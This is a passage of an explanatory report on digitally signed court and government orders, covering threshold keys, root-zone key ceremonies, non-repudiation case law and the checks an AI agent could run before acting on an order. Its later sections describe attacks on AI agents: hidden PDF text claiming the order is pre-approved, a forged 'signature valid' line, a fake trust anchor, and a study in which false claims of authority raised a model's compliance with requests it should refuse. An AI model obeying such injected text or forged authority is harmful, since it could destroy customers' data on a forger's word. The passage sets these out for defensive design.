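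### A court of nine that needs five votes

With nine shares and a threshold of five, the court can lose up to four shares and still sign, and a thief with four can't sign. Fitting this scheme to the law that governs the court is harder.

If two seats on a nine-judge court fall vacant, any five of the remaining seven judges can still sign with a key that requires five shares. But if the law lets a majority of sitting judges decide, four judges can make a valid order and be unable to sign it. The court could create another key with a threshold of four, but four judges could then misuse that key when all nine seats were filled, unless recipients knew when to reject it.

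Recusals cause the opposite error. A judge who withdraws from a case over a conflict of interest still has a working key share. If four judges vote for an order and the recused judge adds a fifth share, the signature verifies even though the order lacks a fifth lawful vote. The signature doesn't show this, though the coordinator's records could.

After a 5–4 vote, all five judges in the majority have to sign. If one of them falls ill, the court can't issue its decision unless a dissenter signs. The court could require dissenters to sign once the vote is over, but a signature share would then mean that the court made the decision, not that the signer voted for it. The court should choose one meaning and publish it. Judges who agree on the result but not on the reasons could sign a short order and publish their opinions separately. The signature on a 5–4 order would look the same as the signature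 on a unanimous one, which would suit a court that keeps its votes secret.

When a judge retires, the others can renew the shares without changing the public key. If Cole retires from the three-judge panel, Ames and Boyd jointly create a random line that starts at zero, for example one that rises by 4 at each step, and add it to the old line. Ames's share becomes 12 + 4 = 16. Boyd's becomes 17 + 8 = 25, which leaves 6 after division by 19. The third share becomes 3 + 12 = 15 and goes to Cole's successor. Old shares no longer work with new ones. For example, Ames's old 12 and the successor's 15 combine to give 1 instead of the private key, 7.

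However, two old shares still give 7. On the court of nine, renewal protects nothing until at least five of the old shares have been erased, and nobody can prove that they have erased a file. If the court suspects that five shares of the same generation have leaked, it needs a new key and has to revoke the old certificate. FROST itself does not include renewal. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires teams that submit designs to discuss such recovery mechanisms.

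### The key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. Its top level, the root zone, has been digitally signed since 2010, and software around the world uses the root's public key as a trust anchor. PTI holds the private key. It is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that contains the key, and to stay present while it is active. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that signs the zone's everyday records. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, they usually meet four times a year to approve the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. Each officer has the physical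 key to a safe-deposit box that holds their credential. PTI's policy sets the PIN of every smart card to 11223344, so security depends on the boxes and on the presence of three officers.

The device produces an ordinary signature, not a threshold signature. It contains the whole private key and enforces the three-officer rule, so anyone with a copy of the key outside the device could sign without the three officers. PTI does split the key that protects the backups among seven holders, any five of whom can rebuild it. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

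The pandemic made it hard to follow the rule that officers attend in person. In March 2020 Kim Davies, who runs PTI, proposed options including obtaining the officers' access keys in advance or drilling open their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the April ceremony went ahead with seven people on site and the officers taking part remotely. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers had sent their safe-deposit keys to staff who acted as their surrogates.

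The operator's staff therefore had access to four credentials when three were enough. The officers had agreed to this and ICANN had announced it beforehand, so it was not an abuse. But the signatures from that ceremony look like any others, so anyone who wants to know whether three independent people controlled the key has to rely on ICANN's published account.

The root zone also shows why a court would want to keep its public key when its members change. According to Wessels and Arends's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017 but waited a year because data suggested that some systems did not yet have the new one. The next key became public in January 2025 and replaced the old one on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN reported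 the change complete but was still assessing reports of affected systems. By contrast, when PTI replaced three crypto officers in late 2024 and early 2025, DNS users did not have to do anything.

### The IACR's lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election in autumn 2025 to fill seven posts, including president and treasurer. It chose Helios, a voting system that encrypts ballots (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key material, and Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result, so no two trustees could read the votes or decide the outcome on their own.

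Moti Yung, a trustee for the IACR's election, lost his private key, so nobody could decrypt the result. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". After a month of voting, members faced a second month, according to heise online's *WTF*. Yung resigned as trustee, and the IACR decided to require only two of three keys in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

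This key decrypted votes, but keys that sign orders involve the same trade-off. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, independently of the others, a system that needs all three trustees fails about 14% of the time. One that needs two of three fails about 0.7% of the time, but two dishonest trustees can then read the votes. Requiring every share also gives each holder a veto, since a holder who dislikes a decision can claim to have lost a key. Members of a board that must act unanimously already have that veto, but if a court that can decide by five votes of nine required every share, it would give each judge a power that the law doesn't.

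### NIST's work on standards

Threshold signing has a published specification but no NIST standard. In January 2026 Brandão and Peralta invited teams to submit designs for public analysis, and they expect a first report in about 2027. The report may recommend further work, so a standard is likely to take longer. Each team must first submit a preview. NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended with talks on 13 October 2026. They include FROST and several schemes for sharing the keys of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature algorithms. Full submissions were originally due on 19 October, but NIST made the final dates depend on the third round of talks.

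Companies that receive court orders may be ready for threshold signatures before courts are, because NIST wants threshold versions of its existing algorithms to produce signatures that ordinary verification software accepts. A court could therefore adopt threshold signing without asking companies to change their software.

### What enough shares do not prove

Joint signatures can be much more secure than a single key. If each of nine judges had a 5% chance per year of having a share stolen, independently of the others, the chance of five or more being stolen in the same year would be about 1 in 30,000. A single key with the same risk would be stolen once every 20 years on average. Bribing or threatening one judge would not be enough to produce a valid signature.

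Thefts of the judges' key shares would be independent only if the judges kept the shares apart. If a registrar stores five of them in one safe, or staff hold the judges' cards and PINs, there is again a single point of failure. A shared computer system creates the same problem, because one intruder could swap the order on all nine judges' devices. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check each message before signing it. For a court, this means each judge's device should display the order it is about to sign, and preferably the devices should not all depend on the same administrator.

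A recipient can't tell from a signature whether five judges took part. If the dealer who split the key secretly kept a copy of the whole key, a signature made with that copy is as valid as one made with five shares. The certificate could state that the key needs five of nine judges, but the certificate authority would be relying on what the court had told it.

Collecting enough signature shares also doesn't prove that a lawful vote took place. Five judges could sign without notifying the other four, or sign one after another without ever meeting. If a board's rules require every director's consent to act outside a meeting, five of nine directors could still produce a valid signature for a decision that lacks that consent. Signatures that name the signers have the same limit. The South Korean martial law document had the right signatures, but the officials had signed it after the event.

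A court could write the missing facts into the order: who received notice, when the judges met, who took part and how they voted. Five judges who signed separately would each vouch for those facts by name, and an agent could compare the names with the list of members and any published recusals. With only nine judges, the extra signatures would add very little data or computation, so a recipient would usually learn more from them than from a threshold signature at little extra burden. Threshold signing would be more useful for the court's electronic seal. If using the seal's key required shares from three registry members, no clerk could seal a false order alone, and the judges' own signatures would still show who had agreed to it.

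## Non-repudiation in law

Suppose a German cloud company deletes a customer's files because of an order that verifies as Judge Morel's. Morel denies signing it, and the customer sues. Companies that sell signing systems often promise "non-repudiation", the claim that a signer cannot later deny having signed. In cryptography, the word means that nobody without the private key could have made the signature, which can be true even if a thief made it with Morel's signing card. In law, it would mean that Morel or her court has to answer for the order whatever she says about it.

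### How the word changed meaning

Cryptographic non-repudiation solves a problem with older methods. *Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) explains the problem with a payment message. Suppose the court and the company share one secret key, and the court uses it to compute a check value for each order. The company can tell that an order came from the court, because nobody else has the key and the company knows it didn't compute the value itself. But it can't prove this to the judge in the customer's lawsuit, since it could have written the order and computed the value. With a digital signature, the company has only the public key, so it can't have made the signature.

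*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) distinguishes technical from legal non-repudiation. Technical non-repudiation is the assurance that the matching private key made the signature. Legal non-repudiation is how well somebody can establish who possessed or controlled that key. Shirey adds that a non-repudiation service provides evidence that people can store and use in a later dispute, but "does not prevent an entity from repudiating a communication".

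Some standards blurred this distinction. X.509 certificates can contain a non-repudiation bit, which Cooper and colleagues describe as meant for services that protect against a signer "falsely denying some action". According to Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column on a Canadian legal website, the designers meant turning the bit on to show an intention to be bound. But the CA sets the bit when it issues the certificate, before Morel has seen any order. The bit is therefore the same for every signature made with her key, including a thief's. Later editions of X.509 renamed it "contentCommitment".

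The stronger meaning also spread through policy papers and advertising. In 1998 an Australian government expert group defined non-repudiation as a property that "prevents an individual or entity from denying" an action, as McCullagh and Caelli (2000) point out in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*. Slaw cites a security device whose maker offered "enhanced" non-repudiation, and questions how something supposed to be absolute could be enhanced.

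Utah went furthest with its Digital Signature Act of 1995. If a signature came from an approved system, the law presumed that the person named in the certificate intended to be bound by the document. Critics objected that ordinary users could lose control of their computers without knowing it. Slaw illustrates their fear with an imagined grandmother who loses her house because she chose a weak password. Utah later repealed the act.

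### The case against holding the signer to it

As with a PIV card, malicious code on the signer's computer could swap one document for another, and Ellison and Schneier point out that requiring a fingerprint for each signature wouldn't prevent this. If the law presumed that Morel had signed, she would have to prove that she hadn't.

McCullagh and Caelli, a lawyer and a computer scientist, note that under the common law a person can always dispute a handwritten signature, either as a forgery or because somebody obtained it by fraud or undue influence. If the person claims forgery, whoever relies on the signature has to prove it genuine. Having an independent witness watch the signing reduces the risk of such disputes. A CA can't replace the witness, because it checks the key holder's identity beforehand and isn't present when someone signs with the key.

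McCullagh and Caelli point out that on an ordinary computer, neither side may have the evidence to prove its case. Morel can't show that malware was on her computer last month if it has since deleted itself, and the company can't show that there was none, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

A signer can also admit to signing a document and still dispute it. Slaw lists grounds such as duress, mistake and mental incapacity. For an official, the most important ground would be a lack of legal power.

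### The case for holding the signer to it

Better equipment makes a false denial harder to believe. If Maria Ortiz denies signing a notice with her PIV card, she has to explain how somebody got the card and the PIN, or how malware used both. Logs can help test her explanation. The critics accept part of this argument. McCullagh and Caelli would leave the burden of proof on the recipient if independent evaluators had examined the security and source code of the signer's system, because the recipient could then meet that burden. Ellison and Schneier think businesses could sign safely on single-purpose computers kept off the network, under a paper contract listing the keys they will accept.

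Certification doesn't settle who made a signature. Estonia's ID cards were certified, but during the ROCA episode a cardholder could reasonably have argued that a stranger had calculated the private key.

The other argument is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the holder is often better placed to prevent it. The holder chooses where to keep the card and knows whether anyone else has the PIN. If holders could escape liability for any signature by denying it, recipients would stop relying on signatures. *Response To "Ten Risks Of PKI"*, an online reply to Ellison and Schneier's criticisms, faults them for ignoring the risks of not using a PKI. A company that receives court orders by email has good reason to worry about those risks.

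### Who must prove what

Statutes divide the burden differently.

| Rule | What the recipient has to prove | What the other side has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU, qualified signature | That the signature is qualified | Whatever national law requires of someone who disputes ink |
| EU, qualified seal | That the seal is qualified | That the data changed or came from somewhere else |
| UNCITRAL model law, 2001 | Four conditions, including the signer's sole control of the key | That the signature was unreliable anyway |
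| US E-SIGN Act, 2000 | That the named person signed | Nothing, until the recipient has some evidence |
| China, electronic seals | That the seal complies with the rules | Probably the same as for a physical seal |

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Tenth Chamber) of 29 February 2024* held that, because EU law treats qualified electronic signatures and handwritten signatures equally, people must be able to contest the former if national law lets them contest the latter. V.B. Trade, a Bulgarian company, had received a tax bill of about €349,000 plus €98,500 in interest. It claimed that the tax officials had not properly signed the documents, all of which were signed electronically. The tax authority replied that nobody could challenge a qualified signature. The court left the dispute about these signatures to the Bulgarian court. The case shows that the recipient of an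 official order can also dispute its signature.

The EU's presumption in favour of qualified seals is stronger, so a ministry that denied issuing an order under its own seal would have to prove that the order did not come from it.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, treats an electronic signature as reliable if it meets four conditions, unless someone shows otherwise. One condition is that the signer alone controlled the signing data at the time. This does little to help the German company, because Morel disputes that she controlled the key.

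UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce, from 1996, protects recipients more. Under Article 13, a recipient may treat a message as the sender's if the recipient correctly followed a checking procedure the sender had agreed to. The same applies if the message came from someone whose relationship with the sender gave them access to the sender's method of identification, such as an assistant with the PIN. McCullagh and Caelli object that this moves the burden to the supposed signer. Australia rejected the article and made people answerable only for messages they sent or authorised.

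The US E-SIGN Act prevents anyone from denying a signature legal effect merely because it is electronic. It contains no presumption about who signed, so the recipient needs other evidence of the signer's identity. The rule doesn't cover court orders, so the act wouldn't help a company that relied on a forged one.

China's 2025 Measures on electronic seals require non-repudiation in the same article that requires a traceable record of each sealing, so the term probably sets a requirement for the system rather than a rule for courts. A government bureau that denied an order under its electronic seal would probably face the same burden as with a physical seal, though it is unclear how heavy that burden is for a government body.

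### People who denied a signature

Most of the useful cases concern loans, because lenders sue over unpaid debts. In February 2015 the Swedish lender 4Finance paid 30,000 kronor into a woman's bank account after someone applied online in her name. The money then moved to her son's account. She denied applying for the loan.

In a Swedish dispute over a loan, a woman said that somebody else had used her electronic signature, and the courts differed mainly over who had the burden of proof. The district court ruled for her because the lender had not shown that she had probably used the signature herself. Sweden's supreme court, Högsta domstolen (2017), ruled against her. It required the lender to show that the signing system met a high standard and that nothing suggested a technical fault. She then had to make it at least plausible that somebody else had used her signature. She failed because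 she had sworn that only she had the device and its code, her reports to the police and bank were vague, and nothing specific suggested a virus.

Högsta domstolen also recognised that, unlike a signature on paper, an electronic signature can be genuine, in the sense that someone used the right code, without showing whether the holder used it.

A second Swedish case concerned a man who gave his partner his BankID, a widely used electronic identity, so that she could pay his share of the household bills. She used it to borrow 20,000 kronor in his name without permission. Two courts ruled for him, but Högsta domstolen (2021) ordered him to repay the 18,273 kronor that the lender claimed, plus interest. By handing over the BankID he had given the lender good reason to think that an authorised person was using it, and his private instructions to his partner didn't matter. The court set two limits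 on this reasoning:

- If someone gets the codes by theft or deception, the holder is not a party to the contract, although the holder may still have to cover some of the loss.
- For unusual transactions, such as larger loans, the lender has less reason to rely on the signature and may have to make further checks.

South Korea's courts treated a victim of deception more harshly. In July 2022 a stranger posing as the victim's daughter got a photograph of a driving licence, bank details and remote control of the victim's phone. That day the stranger obtained a digital certificate in the victim's name and borrowed 90 million won. The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) dismissed the victim's appeal. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary of the ruling, *대법원 2025. 8. 14. 선고 2024다236754 판결*, a bank that has properly checked identity by the legal and technical standards of the time has good reason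 to believe that the application came from the person named. The loan therefore stood, although everyone accepted that an impostor had applied for it. Under the Swedish reasoning, the victim would probably not have been a party to the contract.

Kjørven (2021), in *Ansvarsfordeling etter misbruk av BankID*, explains that a false signature creates no loan agreement in Norway, but a careless BankID holder may owe the bank damages. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *Claim for damages after misuse of BankID* (2020), a married couple had borrowed in another man's name, and nobody knew how they had got his password. The court found that he owed nothing, giving weight to the bank's decision to lend a large sum relying on BankID alone. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *Liability for misuse of BankID*, by contrast, a man had given his former partner his token and password despite knowing about her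 gambling problems. The court found that he had grossly breached his duty of care and that the lender was not to blame.

None of these cases involves a judge or minister who denied signing an order. The closest comparison is the dispute over President Biden's autopen pardons, which also depends on who has to prove authorisation.

### Acting before anyone can object

In the Swedish and Korean loan cases, at least two years passed between the transfer of the money and the court's decision on who should bear the loss. The supposed signer could give evidence, and the court could correct a mistake by ordering a payment. A presumption can be fair in that setting because evidence can rebut it, and it decides only the cases in which evidence is poor.

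When an AI agent receives Morel's order, she has not denied signing it, but she may not know that it exists, so her silence is not evidence that she signed. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 orders with valid signatures come from somebody other than the named judge. The judges could deny those 10 at a trial and explain why, but an agent that presumed every valid signature to be the judge's would carry them all out.

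A small chance that an order is not genuine matters more when nobody can undo the act. As an invented example, suppose that a signed order has a 1% chance of not being genuine, that obeying a genuine order a day late causes 1 unit of harm, and that wrongly deleting a customer's only copy of their files causes 500. Obeying at once has an expected harm of 5, while waiting a day to ask the court has an expected harm of at most 1. If the order only freezes the account, and a wrongful freeze causes 20 units of harm, the expected harm of obeying at once falls to 0.2, and waiting is worse. The same signature, with the same legal presumption behind it, can therefore be enough to justify a freeze but not a deletion.

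The presumptions also weaken when the recipient had reason to be suspicious. Article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 model law doesn't protect a recipient who would have discovered, by taking reasonable care, that the message wasn't from its stated sender. Högsta domstolen's remark about larger loans would be a warning to a company that deleted data on a signature alone, because a deletion order is far less routine than a small loan.

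Even if the company could rely on a presumption, it would have only a defence to the customer's claim. If that defence succeeded, the files would still be gone and the customer would bear the loss. An agent that weighed only its operator's liability would therefore have little reason to question a forged order whose signature verified.

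## What an AI could check before acting on an order

How much an AI agent can check depends mainly on which office sent the order. Software could check almost everything about a CISA subpoena, but a sealed American search warrant contains nothing it can verify.

| System | Key bound to | Who vouches for it | What an outsider can check | Office attested? | Weakness or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
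| US federal signing card | A person | A certificate authority (CA) in the federal PKI | Signature, agency, assurance level, revocation | No | Homeland Security did not always end leavers' access |
| CISA subpoena | A person | The DHS authority and CISA's list | Signature and the signer's period of authority | Yes, on the list | An intruder who could edit the web page could add a signer |
| US federal court order | Nobody | The court's filing system | The docket, unless the order is sealed | Only through the docket | Forged orders, and hackers in the filing system |
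| Estonian ID card | A person | An approved CA on the EU's trusted lists | Signature, its grade, revocation | No | Private keys that strangers could calculate, and copied keys |
| Chinese electronic seal | An institution | A licensed CA | Signature and seal status | The institution only | A clerk can seal an order nobody approved |
| e-Apostille | The authority that issues it | That authority's government | Signature and register entry | Yes | Foreign offices refuse files they can't verify |
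| e-Evidence order | The systems that pass it on | eu-LISA and the member states | The certificate of the national interface | Not to the company | Some states had not designated authorities on time |
| Signed law text | A publisher | The publisher's CA | That the text is unchanged | Not relevant | The signature still verifies after the law changes |
| Threshold key | A group | The group's CA | That enough shares took part | No | One lost share made an election result unreadable |
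| Autopen or scanned signature | Nobody | The office's own records | Nothing in the file | No | Disputed pardons, and judges' signatures pasted onto forgeries |

An outsider can confirm that a particular signer held an office only through CISA's list or an Apostille, both of which are separate from the signer's own certificate.

### One order in sequence

Suppose Judge Morel's court in Lyon rules that a customer of the German cloud company has been selling stolen photographs. The court orders the company to delete everything in the customer's account. The order reaches the company by email as a signed PDF, and an AI agent handles it.

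1. Verify the bytes. The agent's software hashes the signed part of the file and checks Morel's signature with her public key. It also rejects malformed files and impossible signatures, such as the two zeros that Java accepted. *Settled by software*, if someone has tested the code with forged files.
2. Build the chain. The software follows Morel's certificate to a CA on France's trusted list, and then to the European Commission's list. *Settled by software*, once a person has chosen the trust anchor.
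3. Check revocation and time. The software asks the CA for the certificate's status and looks for a trusted timestamp on the signature. It also gets its own timestamp for the order's arrival. *Dependent on an outside record*, because without one the result may be indeterminate.
4. Read only the signed text. The software takes the order's text from the signed range and compares it with an image of the page. *Settled by software* for a simple file. If the text and the image differ, a person has to look.
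5. Look up the order. The agent asks the court's registry whether the order exists and is still in force, using contact details it found independently. For a public American order it would search the docket. *Dependent on an outside record*, and *open* if the order is sealed.
6. Check the office. The agent looks for evidence that Morel was a judge of that court on the day she signed. *Dependent on an outside record* where somebody publishes one, and otherwise *open*.
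7. Check the addressee and the freshness. The agent confirms that the order names this company and this account, that any deadline for acting has not passed, and that the company has not already carried it out. *Settled by software* if the order states these things clearly, and otherwise *open*.

An order that passed all seven steps could still be invalid, because the French court may have no power over a German company, or somebody may have forced Morel to sign.

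American providers have a partial substitute for the fifth step. Ukani and colleagues found that providers sometimes contact the investigator or the responsible prosecutor when a warrant looks wrong. An agent could do the same, using a telephone number from a public source.

Software can finish the first four steps in seconds if the CA responds, but the registry may not reply until the next day. The company could let the agent freeze the account after the fourth step and delete the files only after the court has confirmed the order.

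### Old orders sent again

In a replay, someone who has a copy of a genuine message sends it again. Suppose the company deletes the stolen photographs in March. By June the customer is running a lawful business from the same account, and the photographer who won the case emails the March order to the company again. Morel's signature still verifies, and if the agent checks only whether the order exists in the registry, the order passes that check too.

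The agent can catch a repeated order by keeping the hash of every order it has carried out. The log won't catch an order that originally went to a different hosting company, so the agent also has to check the addressee. A court could make both checks easy by putting the recipient's name, a unique number and a last date for acting into the signed text. US search warrants already have a period of validity, but subpoenas do not, according to Ukani and colleagues. A permanent injunction can't have an end date, so the agent would have to ask the court whether it still applies.

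The log can fail to catch a duplicate if two copies of an order arrive together and two instances of the agent handle them, because each could check the log before the other has written to it. Repeating a deletion does no extra harm, but repeating a €10,000 payment from a customer's account would cost the customer €20,000 in total. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe the same fault in payment systems, where two simultaneous requests read the same balance and together exceed a limit. The agent can prevent this by checking the log and claiming the order in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

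### Attestations of office

The sixth step is the hardest to automate because few signing certificates state the signer's office. An attestation of office would supply that information. It is a signed statement that a person holds a certain post, issued by a body in a position to know.

An older form of this is the attribute certificate. As specified in the *PKS Zertifikatsprofil* (2017) from TeleSec, a German certificate provider, it contains an issuer, a serial number, a validity period and one or more attributes, but no public key. It identifies the holder either by name or by the issuer and serial number of the holder's main certificate.

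For example, France's justice ministry could issue an attribute certificate saying that the holder of certificate 4711 is a judge in Lyon during 2026. If an AI agent received an order signed by Morel, it would verify the ministry's signature on the attribute certificate, check that Morel's own certificate is number 4711 and check that she signed in 2026. If Morel left the bench in May, the ministry could revoke the attribute certificate without affecting her main certificate, which she also uses to sign her tax return. The serial number changes whenever she renews her main certificate, so the ministry would then have to issue a new attribute certificate. Identifying her by name would avoid this, but two people might share the name.

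Some European countries already attest office for notaries and similar officials:

- In Germany, an electronic notarial deed has to carry proof that the signer is a notary. The proof is an attribute inside the notary's qualified certificate, and the software of the registry courts reads it automatically.
- In Austria, according to the statute on the legal website JUSLINE, notaries have one signature reserved for public deeds and another for their other official business. They request the certificates through their chamber.
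- In Switzerland, an official signs an electronic deed, and then a national register called UPReg adds its own seal to confirm that the official is admitted. EJPD's *Erstellung elektronischer öffentlicher Urkunden und elektronischer Beglaubigungen*, an ordinance from the justice ministry, requires the signer to leave room for that seal.

The Swiss method gives a recipient the most evidence, because the confirmation is inside the file and comes from the body that admits the officials. The advantage of the Austrian method is that software could reject a deed signed with the key a notary uses for ordinary business, and it could do so without asking anyone.

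An agent has to read the certificate attribute that states the signer's office, because it can't infer the office from the issuer. The German Federal Chamber of Notaries runs its own certificate authority, but its *Certificate Policy of the Certification Authority* (2024) also allows certificates for the chamber's employees and for others whose work is connected to notaries or the judiciary. An agent that treated every certificate from the chamber as a notary's could obey an order signed by an office worker.

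The EU's newer form is the electronic attestation of attributes, such as a university degree, which a person can keep in the digital identity wallet (European Union, 2024). Qualified attestations come from a provider that a state has approved. Public bodies can also issue their own from official sources such as professional registers, and they sign these with a qualified certificate, according to Namirial, a company that sells trust services. An agent could therefore check a ministry's signature through the same trusted lists it uses for Morel's.

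The AI would also have to confirm that the attestation's issuer is the body responsible for the register of judges. Otherwise a forger could use their company's qualified seal to attest that they were a judge, and the seal would verify. People present wallet attestations to a website in a live exchange, but an order travels as a file, so the court's software would have to put the attestation into the file before Morel signed.

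Public examples of states issuing such attestations to judges or ministers are hard to find in late 2026, which is unsurprising because member states have until the end of the year to offer the wallets. For now, an agent checking whether Morel is a judge will usually have to consult a court directory or call the court.

### Why a language model should not judge a signature

A language model generates text from text. When asked whether the signature on an order is valid, it will probably answer, but it may base its answer on the letterhead, the wording and the typed name, all of which a forger controls.

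The calculation is also unsuitable for a model to do without running a program. The toy check on KEEP took one small cube, 16³. If the signed part of a real order is 8,000 bytes long, SHA-256, a common hash function, processes it in 126 blocks with 64 rounds of arithmetic each, or 8,064 rounds in total. Checking a 2,048-bit RSA signature with the usual public exponent, 65,537, then takes 17 multiplications of numbers up to 617 digits long, with a division after each. One wrong digit makes the result wrong. An ordinary program does all this correctly in less than a millisecond.

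A model that can run programs could call the verifier, which is much better, but the order's text might still influence what the model does next. For example, a forger could hide a line in the PDF claiming that the court's gateway has already approved the order and that the failed check is a known error.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents that Google announced in September 2025, treats the agent as a potential attacker. All validation "MUST happen in deterministic code", even when a language model does the rest of the work. For orders, this means the program that deletes files should not run until the verifying program has recorded an approval for the hash of that exact order. A model deceived by hidden text could then request the deletion but couldn't carry it out.

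### What a "signature valid" message is worth

Even when a program does the checking, the model often learns the result as a line of text. That line is only as reliable as the control over what reaches the model and over the list of trust anchors. Three attacks show why:

- A forger types "signature valid" into the email. To prevent this, the result has to arrive by a route that no outside document can write to.
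- The software verifies one file and the model reads another. The result should therefore include the hash of the verified file and the text itself.
- Somebody adds a home-made CA to the list under the name of the Lyon court, so every order the forger writes verifies.

The third attack is the most serious, because the company's own staff could carry it out. A manager who wanted to destroy embarrassing files could add a fake court to the list, sign an order and let the agent delete them, and the log would show the company obeying a judge. Changes to the list should require two people and leave a permanent record. The agent should not be able to edit the list, because an agent with broad access to its own server might otherwise follow an instruction in a document to change it.

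A one-word result also gives too little information, as Ukani and colleagues concluded for American warrants. For an order like Morel's, the software could report who signed it, which trust anchor the certificate chain led to, the time by which the signature provably existed, and which of the seven steps remain open.

### Developers' rules and a test of false authority

AI developers have published rules for how their models should treat text that claims authority. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It also asks them to treat instructions in a document that a user shares, such as an email, as information rather than commands. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly give no authority by default to instructions in file attachments or tool outputs.

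Under these rules, the agent would not act on Morel's order just because it was in its inbox. It would act because the cloud company had told it to handle court orders. This protects customers from forgers, but the company could also choose not to give its agent any instructions about courts. Anthropic also asks for more caution about requests that loosen a model's behaviour than about requests that tighten it, which fits the idea of freezing files on weaker evidence than deleting them.

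Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) used 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to test whether persuasion techniques would make it comply with requests it should refuse. In one test, researchers asked how to make lidocaine, a regulated drug. The model complied 4.7% of the time when the request said that someone who knew nothing about AI had assured the user it would help, and 95.2% of the time when the request attributed that assurance to Andrew Ng, a well-known AI developer. The researchers offered no proof of either assurance.

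The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. The request was for information, and an agent asked to delete files may also behave differently. But the result is a strong reason not to let the model decide whether an order is authentic, since a forged order would name a judge.

### Signed instructions to AI agents

Signed authorisations for AI agents already exist in commerce, and they show what a well-designed order might contain. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a website contacted by an AI agent should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. The proposal builds on the way people already let an app read their calendar. With a court order, the agent has to verify who is giving the instruction, but both cases need a signed statement of who authorised what.

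The Agent Payments Protocol puts such statements into signed records called mandates. Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000 and won't be there when they go on sale:

1. The agent repeats the task back to the user. The user approves it on a screen run by ordinary code, for example with a fingerprint.
2. That screen signs an open mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. Each contains the limits, the agent's public key and preferably a short expiry time.
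3. The agent finds tickets, and the merchant signs the contents of the basket.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this basket with its own private key. They contain the basket's hash.
5. The merchant and the payment provider check the signatures, the hash and the limits in code.
6. They return signed receipts.

If a misleading advertisement persuades the agent to buy tickets for $1,200, the purchase fails the limit check. The merchant can also bring the user back to approve the purchase directly. The protocol forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but this rule applies to the agent, so a cautious merchant would also keep its own list of used mandates.

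Most parts of a mandate have a counterpart in a court order:

| Mandate | Counterpart in a court order | Do orders have it now? |
|---|---|---|
| User's signature | Judge's signature or court's seal | Not as a rule in US federal courts |
| Limits on the purchase | Accounts and dates covered | Yes, but in prose |
| Agent's public key | The company that must act | Usually only as a name |
| Expiry time | Last date for acting | US warrants yes, subpoenas no |
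| Signed receipt | Signed confirmation to the court | Not generally |

A forged order is hard to catch partly because the court never hears about it. American investigators often have to notify the court once they have received the data, but a forger won't. If the company sent a receipt to the court's published address, a clerk could see that no such order existed. Sending it before acting on the order could also prevent the harm.

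An agent that receives a court order has to check the judge's office as well as their identity, because a judge's authority comes from the office. Proof of identity is nearly enough for a spending mandate, because users can authorise spending from their own accounts. Blackburn and colleagues try to solve the problem of checking authority within companies with a versioned record of who may act, in what role, within what limits and for how long. Software checks the record when the agent acts, because a finance director's authority, for example, may have changed since the last check. The paper is weak evidence of how the system performs, because it describes a design by executives of ChainIT, the company that sells it.

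*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes other designs that could be applied to government and court orders. In one, an intermediary holds the credentials and performs the operation, so the agent never has them. In another, called VERA, an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. A duty to preserve files could work the same way. If two courts order a company to keep the same files and one withdraws its order, the company must still keep them.

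Standards for this are still at an early stage. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the protocol would pass to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for login standards. The alliance has one working group on delegating actions to agents, initially chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and another on payments. Kaushik, its chief technology officer, warns that without a standard each company will build its own incompatible scheme. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports hopes that Europe's identity wallets will become the foundation for these standards.

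NIST is at an earlier stage. It published a concept paper in February 2026 and received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. That autumn it was still working out baseline requirements, such as how to tell agents from people and how to establish who delegated what. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when this kind of work begins. These projects concern users and companies that instruct agents, so courts and ministries would have to ask to have their own needs included.

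### Restraint or an official look

A possible objection to authenticating orders with digital signatures and public-key infrastructure is that it might make abuse easier by making it look official. People who want AI to obey the law disagree, but both views have some merit.

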